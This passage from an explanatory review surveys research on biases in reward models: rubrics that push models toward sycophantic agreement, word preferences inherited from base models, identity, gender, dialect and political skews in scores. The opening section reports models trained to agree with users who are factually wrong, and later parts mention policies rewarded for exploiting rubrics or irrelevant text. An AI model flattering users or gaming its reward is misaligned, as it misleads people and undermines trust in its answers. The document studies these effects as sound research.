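The wording of the criteria can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value they also wrote a rubric that favoured its opposite, then trained a small Llama model on each rubric with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, the average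 rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9 per cent with the rubrics that emphasised the values, 36.9 per cent with the rubrics that favoured their opposites, and 37.9 per cent with a neutral judge.

The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. A careful reader could have found and removed the faulty criteria in this experiment. A rubric with 329 criteria takes much longer to check, and a criterion such as "supportiveness" may look harmless until someone reads how the judge is told to score it.

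The gap between the two sets of rubrics also grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. Gaebler and colleagues instead trained their models to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates, so the models could not search for new answers that exploited the rubric. It is still unknown whether the sycophancy penalty would work under reinforcement learning.

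## "Freedom" or "love": value preferences inherited from the base model

Part of reward models' preference for agreement comes from the preference data, in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often. Other preferences have no source in that data. Two reward models trained on the same pairs with the same settings can still give different scores because they started from different base models. Most of the evidence comes from the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which has no correct answer.

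### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and symbols. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, which is few enough to test every one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model the question about the greatest thing, with each token in turn as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This method, exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers. It doesn't extend to longer answers, because Gemma 2's vocabulary allows about 65 billion answers of two tokens.

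The researchers searched ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. Of these two, the Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36.

This contrast is weaker in the scores than in the rankings. The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" at 3.25, just below "freedom", and lower-case "love" at 2.28. On the Bradley-Terry scale, "freedom" would beat "LOVE" 53 per cent of the time and "love" 75 per cent of the time. Writing "love" in capitals therefore raised the score nearly as much as replacing it with "freedom".

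Among the ten models, those with the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly. On its own, the base model accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in how similar two rankings were. But when Christian and colleagues added the models' positions on RewardBench to the analysis, those positions explained most of the similarity, and the base model explained only a little more. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five on RewardBench, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion or ranked above tenth.

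In the search, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was still significant in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". A base model learns to predict text, so it gives common words higher probabilities, and the researchers suspect that some of this tendency carries over into the reward scores.

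### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether "love" and "freedom" belonged to a wider pattern, using two categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

The words came from the Big Two dictionary, which experts compiled by hand to measure agency and communion in written text. Many entries are stems such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion would have turned "win*" into "winter". Psychologists validate such dictionaries by checking whether word counts agree with experimental results or with people's self-descriptions. This validation supports the claim that the words express agency or communion, but it doesn't show that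 a reward model's ranking of them measures a value the way a person's use of them might.

The study used the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Half were positive, such as "What is the best thing in the world? Please answer in one word only", and half asked for the worst thing. For each model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category.

On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The reversal matters because a model that simply favored certain words would rank them higher regardless of the question.

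The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups followed normal distributions, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The groups therefore overlap a great deal. The top ten tokens, which matter most for training a policy, differ more clearly:

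| Average over the reward models | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion tokens in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency tokens in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Position of the communion tokens | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Position of the agency tokens | none | 6.67 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion tokens than agency tokens in their top tens, and they ranked the communion tokens higher. They favored agency only in comparison with Gemma, and the model that ranked "freedom" first was not typical of the group.

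Christian and colleagues repeated the test with a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher as answers to both "best" and "worst", so these differences may reflect a general bonus for the words rather than a judgement about what is good.

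### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the base models should show them too. The researchers measured the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions, and so did the pretrained versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The difference between the two families therefore predates any preference training.

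To find out which words separate the families most, the researchers turned the formula for the optimal policy around. Any language model π₂ can be treated as the result of training another model, π₁, on some reward. Solving the formula for that reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this implicit reward is high for answers that Llama gives more often than Gemma.

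In practice, very rare tokens dominate the log ratio. A token with probability 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁸ under Llama is 10,000 times more probable under Llama, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama, the weighted score is

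½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.05 and Llama with probability 0.60. The log ratio is ln 12, or 2.48, and the average probability is 0.325, so the weighted score is 0.325 × 2.48 = 0.81. Some other invented probabilities show what the weighting does:

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.81 |
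| "Love" | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 | −0.78 |
| A stray symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The log ratio alone would rank the stray symbol first, but the weighted score puts "Freedom" at the top, "Love" at the bottom and the symbol near zero. However, the weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. With β = 1, the log ratio multiplies Gemma's 0.05 by 12, which gives exactly Llama's 0.60, whereas the weighted score multiplies it by only 2.2. The weighted score is best read as a measure of visible difference between the models.

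To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores. Weighting by the fine-tuned model's probability alone worked equally well, but they chose the average of the two models' probabilities because swapping the models then only reverses the sign of every score.

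In the comparison of the real Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39. The lowest score, −0.51, was for the mark that starts bold type, so the largest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. The rest of the list fits the two categories less neatly. "Friend" and "Har", which may be the start of "Harmony", were among the ten tokens most typical of Llama. But "Freedom" leaned towards Llama more than "Love" did in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

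These comparisons concern the language models' own answers. A reward model built from one of them has a new final layer, so it may not keep the same preferences. How a reward model generalises also depends on how developers derive its score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin (2026) attributes large differences in generalisation to design choices that look minor.

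### Training from different starting points

The ten public models differ in size and rank, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. The two datasets were the Skywork collection of about 77,000 preference pairs and Unified Feedback, from which they took samples of about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on the saved copies.

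With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently contained some information about these words, but not enough to close the gap.

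Training on more data reduced the final gap between the Gemma- and Llama-based models, and the choice of dataset made little difference. The gap had largely closed at about 100,000 pairs. The full Unified Feedback dataset has about 850,000, so developers can train on far more pairs without collecting new judgements. With enough of this existing data, the base model's effect may therefore disappear for this one preference and these two small models.

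Two other results suggest that the base model's influence can last longer. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap from the other models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. It was still there after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Two "generalizable reward models" (GRMs), which another group had built on Gemma and Llama, also still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs.

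GRMs, however, are trained with an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its preferences. The best-known example, the 2025 study's pair of models in which one ranked "LOVE" first and the other "freedom", consisted of GRMs. In the 2026 study's own Llama-based model, trained on Skywork without that term, the top token at the end of training was "groot", followed by "LOVE". The medians over many words still differed between Llama and Gemma, but the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" as top words did not recur.

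### Why the same data can leave a gap

The study does not establish how a reward model inherits the preference from its base model. One possible explanation is that the preference pairs don't determine how the reward model should rank some responses, so those rankings depend on the base model's internal representation.

Suppose each chosen answer is one unit warmer and one unit more empowering than the rejected one, and annotators choose it 80 per cent of the time. To match that rate, the reward model must give the two features a combined bonus of 1.39. The data doesn't determine how to divide that bonus, because warmth and empowerment always appear together.

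Now take two base models. The first represents warmth twice as strongly as empowerment, so one unit of each changes its activations by (2, 1). The second represents empowerment twice as strongly, which gives (1, 2). If only a linear final layer learns, starting from zero, gradient descent moves its weights in proportion to these activations. With the first base model the weights become k · (2, 1), and the bonuses are 4k for warmth and k for empowerment. They must add up to 1.39, so k is 0.28:

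| | Bonus for warmth | Bonus for empowerment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Second base model | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1.39 |

Both reward models fit the preference data equally well and would perform the same on a test of similar pairs. But when one answer is only warm and the other only empowering, the first model scores the warm answer 0.83 points higher, and the second scores the empowering answer higher by the same amount. Training on more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change this difference. Training on pairs where one answer is warmer and the other more empowering would give both models the same bonuses, and larger datasets contain more of these pairs. This would explain why the gap narrowed with more data, although the effect could be more complicated in the real reward models because their training adjusted many layers.

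### How much a one-word answer can show

Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers, so a single token is an unusual input for a reward model, and the results are sometimes strange. The Qwen-based model trained on Skywork gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licences. Averages from such a ranking may still be informative, but the ranking is weak evidence about how the model would score a paragraph on family or ambition.

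Christian and colleagues respond that longer answers show the same patterns. Their 2025 study used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an optimisation method that starts from filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. One of the highest-scoring short answers it found was "LOVE" in bold type, with a score of 9.05. A longer answer it found, to the question "What is the best thing ever?", contained the phrase "authentic Love".

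These searches used a single reward model, built on Gemma, so they can't show that a Llama-based model would favour agency in longer answers. They do show that the Gemma-based model's preference for "love" extends beyond one token. Formatting also had a large effect. "LOVE" scored 4.56 without the bold marks, and adding them raised the score by about 4.5 points, while replacing "LOVE" with "HOPE" lowered it by only 0.4.

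The study trained no policy on any of these rewards, so its claims about deployed assistants are inferences. The closed-form policy, which combines the reference model's preferences with the reward, indicates what to look for. If the policy and the reward model both come from Llama, they should favor the same word. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't correct this, because the reference model has the same preference. If a Gemma-based reward model trains a Llama policy, the two preferences should partly cancel. The Llama-based GRM scored "freedom" 1.08 points above "love", which at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of "freedom" over "love" by nearly 9, though few prompts in ordinary use offer such a direct choice between the two.

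### Whether policies keep their starting preferences

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies from different base models and measured how each model balanced honesty against kindness. In their test, a speaker has tasted a cake and privately rated it from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would tell the baker. The eight options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

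They interpreted the choices with a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It gives each remark u a total utility,

U(u) = w₁ · (how well u conveys the true rating) + w₂ · (how good u makes the listener feel) + w₃ · (how well u projects the intended balance of honesty and kindness),

and makes a remark more probable as its utility rises. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating, and the second is the rating the listener would expect.

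In an example with a one-star cake and no third term, suppose "terrible" leads the listener to infer one star with probability 0.8 and to expect 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" gives 0.25 and 2.4 stars. With w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2, "terrible" has a utility of 0.06 and "not amazing" has −0.63, so the blunt remark is more likely. With w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6, the utilities are 0.63 and 0.89, so the polite remark is more likely. The researchers estimated a model's weights from its choices.

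They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, using both PPO and direct preference optimization. In every combination, Qwen gave more weight than Llama to conveying the true rating and less to projecting an image. UltraFeedback moved both models towards information and hh-rlhf moved both towards kindness, but neither dataset made the two models converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, which resembles the early narrowing in the reward models.

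The exception was the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, which ended at about the same value in all four PPO runs. Direct preference optimization, however, left Qwen more inclined than Llama to project honesty. The experiment shows that a policy's starting point can still affect it after training. Because the PPO runs all used one reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama, the experiment does not show that a reward model passes on what it inherited. Each preference stage was only one pass through the data, so longer training might have brought the models closer.

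The training method affects how long a preference lasts. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different preferences by fine-tuning them on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, whatever its initial strength. When they used direct preference optimization instead, a balanced mixture barely changed each copy's preference, and removing a strong one took a clear majority of answers from the opposing party.

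The two training objectives explain the difference. Suppose a model answers "love" 80 per cent of the time and "freedom" 20 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of each answer teaches it to give each half the time. Direct preference optimization instead fits an implicit reward, which measures change from the reference model. Equal numbers of pairs in each direction imply no reward gap, so the model stays at 80 and 20. An ordinary reward model has no reference model in its loss, so balanced pairs would pull the gap between its scores for the two answers towards zero. We should therefore expect inherited preferences in reward models mainly where the preference data contains few direct comparisons.

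Liu and colleagues also found that the planted preferences passed from larger models to smaller ones trained on their outputs, even when the training texts contained no explicit opinion questions. A model trained on text written by another company's model may acquire some of that model's preferences.

Post-training can still change values substantially. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a study from the MATS research programme, followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage of its development. The researchers ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them, using about 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It changed little in the final reinforcement learning stage, which used only automatically checkable rewards. Many of the shifts reflected a general change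 in willingness to refuse requests. This is compatible with the Qwen and Llama comparison, since training can change every model's values substantially and still leave a difference between models that started with different values.

### In what sense this is a bias

Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and many developers would accept both. The intended content gives no reason to rank either word first, so a reward model that prefers one isn't making the same kind of mistake as when it scores a padded answer above a better short one.

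The preference can be called a bias because nobody chose it. In the controlled runs, both reward models learned from the same human judgements, so the difference between them can't reflect what the annotators wanted. A developer who switches from Llama to Gemma for cost or accuracy also changes how the reward model ranks these words, even if the preference data stays the same. Detecting this requires comparing two reward models built on different base models, whereas the usual counterfactual test compares two texts.

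It is harder to say which of the two is biased, because a reward model must extrapolate to questions its data doesn't cover, and something other than the data has to determine how. Christian and colleagues looked for an outside standard in EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of people, things and ideas. It had collected 1.8 million comparisons from about 12,500 users. They ranked "Universe" first, while five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and reward models, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. The human ranking can't serve as the correct one either, because the site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

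To settle the matter, a developer would have to decide how such answers should score and add preference pairs that compare them directly. Equal scores might be a sensible target for a question about the greatest thing ever. But when a user is choosing between a promotion abroad and staying near an ill parent, the better answer depends on the user's circumstances, and a fixed preference for either agency or communion could distort the advice. None of these experiments tested reward models on questions like this.

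## Race, gender and politics in reward scores

Neither "love" nor "freedom" was a wrong answer, so it was hard to say which reward model was biased. Bias is usually easier to identify with race and gender, since the same legal advice is equally good whoever wrote it. It is harder with politics, because opposing political statements differ in content, and sometimes one is true and the other false.

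### A sentence about the writer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's choice changes when an answer opens with a statement of identity: "I am a woman.", "I am a man.", "I am black.", "I am white." or "I am hispanic." The statement describes the person giving the advice, not the person asking for it.

Four of the training datasets came from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of comments, where upvotes indicate which comment readers preferred. Each dataset covered one forum, and the four forums were about legal advice, human resources, academic life and simple explanations. The researchers also used hh-rlhf, in which a language model wrote the answers. They trained reward models from seven base models: OPT-350M, Flan-T5-large, GPT-J 6B, Falcon 7B, Llama 7B, and the 7-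 and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Unlike most reward models, these read both answers together. They score the text with the answers in each order, and M(q, a₁, a₂) equals 1 if the order with a₁ first scores higher, and 0 otherwise. One metric uses the same answer a on both sides and changes only the opening sentence:

w(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a), and ω = w − 0.5.

An unbiased model would pick each opening half the time, so ω would be 0. Its extremes are −0.5 and 0.5. The other metric puts p₁ before a₁, the answer that people preferred, and p₂ before the other answer:

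acc(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + a₁, p₂ + a₂), and α = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none).

Suppose "I am a woman." beats "I am a man." on 9 of 10 identical answers. Then w is 0.9 and ω is 0.4. Suppose also that the model ranks 8 of 10 real pairs correctly without the sentences, but only 7 when the better answer opens with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." Then α is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The measured values for Llama 2 7B on legal advice were close to these:

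| Opening A against opening B | How often A wins on identical answers | Change in accuracy with A on the worse answer and B on the better one (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 90.5% | −9.2 |
| Woman against none | 98.8% | −18.0 |
| Man against none | 93.0% | −3.7 |
| Black against white | 79.4% | −10.2 |
| Black against Hispanic | 81.9% | −1.9 |
| Black against none | 99.4% | −15.2 |

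Accuracy was 79 per cent without any added sentence, so even a win rate near 100 per cent left most real pairs in the right order. As with the skew for lists and jargon, a win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how large. The largest effects come from comparing an answer that has an identity sentence with one that has none. Reddit comments that open with something personal might earn more upvotes, so comparisons between two identities are better evidence of racial or gender bias. Those effects were still large. On the human resources forum, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered the same base model's accuracy to 47 per cent, below chance.

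On all four forums, the reward models favoured "woman" over "man", and usually "black" over "Hispanic" and "Hispanic" over "white". On hh-rlhf, "white" tended to score higher than "black", and the models favoured answers without any statement of identity. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a statement looks unnatural in a machine-written answer.

The study attributes the bias mainly to the preference data. The base models differed when asked which answer was better. Flan-T5-large strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", for example, and Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models had similar preferences. Here the data mostly overrode what the models had learned in pretraining, whereas the gap between "love" and "freedom" partly survived. The study doesn't trace the preferences to particular comments, so it is unclear why readers' upvotes would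 teach a model to favour women.

To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair with randomly drawn openings and kept the original label. Each opening then appears about equally often on chosen and rejected answers, so no opening predicts the label. With Llama 2 7B, the preferences between identities fell close to zero and the changes in accuracy shrank substantially, while ordinary accuracy barely moved. They plot these reductions but don't give exact figures. Training with the race sentences also reduced the bias from the gender sentences somewhat, and vice versa. The retrained models still clearly preferred answers with no opening sentence. Balanced labels don't explain this preference, although a very small score bonus would be enough to produce a high win rate.

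This remedy assumes that the writer's identity never matters, which is wrong when someone asks to hear from women who have had a particular operation. It also covers only stated identity. In the discrimination experiment with the causal reward model, the effect of gender grew when only a name suggested it.

### Pronouns and stereotypes

Public reward models don't share one direction of gender bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies and examined five in detail. They used WinoGender, which contains versions of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the pronoun. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama scored the male version higher about 73 per cent of the time, while Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored the female version higher about 65 per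 cent of the time. ArmoRM was close to even. The models' developers used partly overlapping preference data, so the convergence that Kumar and colleagues observed may require training on exactly the same data.

StereoSet, another test, pairs a stereotyped continuation of a short text with an anti-stereotyped one. The Skywork model chose the stereotype in 64 per cent of the pairs about gender and 58 per cent of those about occupations, but in only 43 per cent for race and 40 per cent for religion, which left its overall rate near even at 51 per cent. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse. ArmoRM, which had looked unbiased on pronouns, chose the gender stereotype 67 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the five models. A high position on RewardBench did not predict a smaller gender bias on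 WinoGender.

Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at its main task. InternLM2 7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but coherent one in 56 per cent of pairs. A policy trained on its scores could therefore be rewarded for irrelevant text. However, the rate fell to about 13 per cent when Ghazaryan and Dönmez's prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

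### The same meaning in another dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 reward models score AAL and what it calls White Mainstream English. The researchers took 1,843 examples without programming code from RewardBench and rewrote the prompt and both answers using rules for AAL grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

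All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. When the PIN question was in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal above the answer that disclosed the number, but it reversed that ranking when the question was in AAL.

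In direct comparisons of the two versions of each answer, every reward model scored the mainstream version higher, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. The mainstream version still scored higher when the prompt was in AAL, with a d between 0.34 and 0.85. Training a policy on these scores would push it to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

These results depend on the quality of the rewriting. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated texts produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a reward model could be penalising odd text as well as the dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets with mainstream rewrites. On these, nine models significantly favoured AAL, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. But tweets without a prompt are unlike an assistant's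 answers, so this test is also inconclusive.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a follow-up, also found no uniform penalty. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream English and AAL, each with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but which version scored higher depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores were 0.43 points higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and 0.14 points higher with AAL for planning problems. The standardised differences were small (d of at most 0.25).

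In this test the dialect changes in the prompt, so a constant bonus for either dialect would cancel out in training, like a bonus for food in the review experiments. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured matters more because it means the ranking of answers within a prompt has changed.

Elle also used the token search from the "love" and "freedom" experiments. Dialect-only tokens such as "wanna" scored 0.55 points higher on average than mainstream-only tokens such as "Calculate". But those words differ in meaning, and neither is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dialect.

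### Training for truth and finding a political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, reported that three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, with the strongest lean in the largest model. Preference data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness and truth, so the researchers tested whether truth alone would produce the lean. Reward models trained only to recognise true statements usually scored left-leaning statements higher too.

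They used four datasets of true and false statements:

- TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions.
- FEVER contains claims about people and things, based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ contains school science questions.
- The fourth dataset contains about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated for the study.

The researchers turned each dataset into preference pairs, with the true statement as the chosen answer. They trained reward models on these pairs, starting from the 160-million, 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open family of base models. They repeated the training five times for each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, splitting the data differently each time.

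To measure the lean, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. The researchers report telling GPT-3.5 to match the statements in style and length, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction.

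The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. All three base models come from one family with the same pretraining data, so the combinations are not independent tests.

The lean also varied with the topic. The researchers fitted a regression with a general effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones:

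| Topic | Trained on truth | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Education | +0.02 | −0.41 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |

Most of the gaps in the truth-trained models are small. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.23 means the left-leaning statement about unions would win 56 per cent of the time. Under strong optimisation, with β = 0.1, the same gap would multiply the statement's odds by about 10. Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy, so this effect is calculated rather than observed.

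### Checks on the training data

A truth dataset could teach a political lean directly if it contained political claims. The researchers searched each dataset for political keywords and read the matches. About 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of each of the other datasets was political, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 classify 1,000 examples from each dataset, and this found very little political content. Before training, they removed the political examples they had identified, so those examples can't explain the lean, though the searches could have missed some.

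They also trained a simple classifier, whose only inputs are sequences of up to three words, to test whether the false statements resembled right-leaning ones in style. On the generated facts, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs.

This check could miss a shortcut at the level of concepts. Many false statements in FEVER are denials, such as the claim that Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports. Several right-leaning statements in the published sample also oppose something, such as basic income or spending on public transport. A reward model could learn to give denials of any kind lower scores, just as the review classifiers learned "food" as a concept rather than a list of words. But many true answers in TruthfulQA are also denials, so this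 shortcut can't explain the lean for every dataset. Fulay and colleagues do not settle where the lean comes from.

### Later evidence on the lean

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test related claims about chat models and do not repeat the truth training. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire for voters. The models' answers were closer to those of left-leaning parties, especially for larger models, and the language of the questions also affected the results. The effect of size matches the one in reward models, but larger models learn both more facts and more associations from their training text, so size can't show which of the two causes the lean.

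*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that chat models made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, and that base models also leaned left, but less strongly. Preference training may therefore strengthen an existing lean. But earlier research cited by Fulay and colleagues found that base models leaned right.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) turned the scores of seven reward models into distributions over the answers to American opinion surveys and compared them with those of 60 social groups. The closest matches were people from the South with less formal education, which complicates the description "left-leaning". Fulay and colleagues also tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant, so the choice of test can change the political description of similar models. The survey method may also favour groups whose members disagree among themselves,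 because a reward model that scores the options almost equally produces a nearly even distribution, which resembles the spread of answers in those groups.

### When a lean would be an error

If true statements agree with one side's positions more often, some people would say that a reward model trained for truth ought to lean toward that side. This argument rests on four premises.

It correctly assumes that politically contested topics include factual claims. For example, one SciQ question asks what is mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the correct answer is human actions.

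It also assumes that the true claims favour one side overall. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in trust in science and in susceptibility to misinformation, but this research describes people and doesn't measure how many true claims favour each side. Any such count would depend on which claims were included, and what is considered political changes over time and between countries.

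The argument also assumes that a truth score should follow the facts even when the result is politically uneven. There is a good case for this, because to give both sides the same average score, developers would have to mark down some true claims or mark up some false ones. The unconditional penalty in the review experiments had the same fault when the planted phrase usually accompanied correct answers.

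The argument mostly fails on its remaining premise, that the tested statements are true or false. Whether the law should require paid family leave depends on people's values as well as the policy's effects. Most of the published TwinViews examples are policy preferences of this kind, though some include a factual prediction, such as that clean energy will create jobs. Even if one side were right about more facts, that would be no reason for a truth score to rate its policies higher.

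*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends the lean on different grounds, arguing that it follows from alignment itself. If developers train a model to avoid harm and treat people fairly, and one political side puts more weight on those aims, the lean partly reflects what the developers intended. This argument could apply to reward models trained on general preferences, but it applies less well to those trained on truthfulness data, which was meant to reward only accuracy.

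An average lean can't distinguish a real correlation from a shortcut. Suppose 60 per cent of the factual claims associated with the left are true, and 40 per cent of those associated with the right. One reward model gives every true claim +1 and every false claim −1. Another ignores the facts and gives each claim the average for its side:

| Reward model | True, left | True, right | False, left | False, right | Average lean to the left |
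|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Tracks political side | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Researchers can tell the two models apart by comparing true claims only with true claims, and false claims only with false ones. The gap between left and right is then zero for the model that tracks truth and 0.4 for the other. Statements of pure policy preference would allow a similar test, because a score that tracks only truth should not favor either side's preferences. Researchers could also retrain the reward model with extra true claims that the right tends to accept and the left tends to doubt. If the lean on policy then disappeared, it must have come from an association that the new data broke.

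None of the studies described here ran these tests on truth-trained reward models. The existing results suggest that a shortcut explains at least part of the lean, because the lean appears on policy statements and is stronger for labour unions than for climate change, where facts play a larger role. These results don't show how a reward model scores contested facts, where a lean could be accurate.

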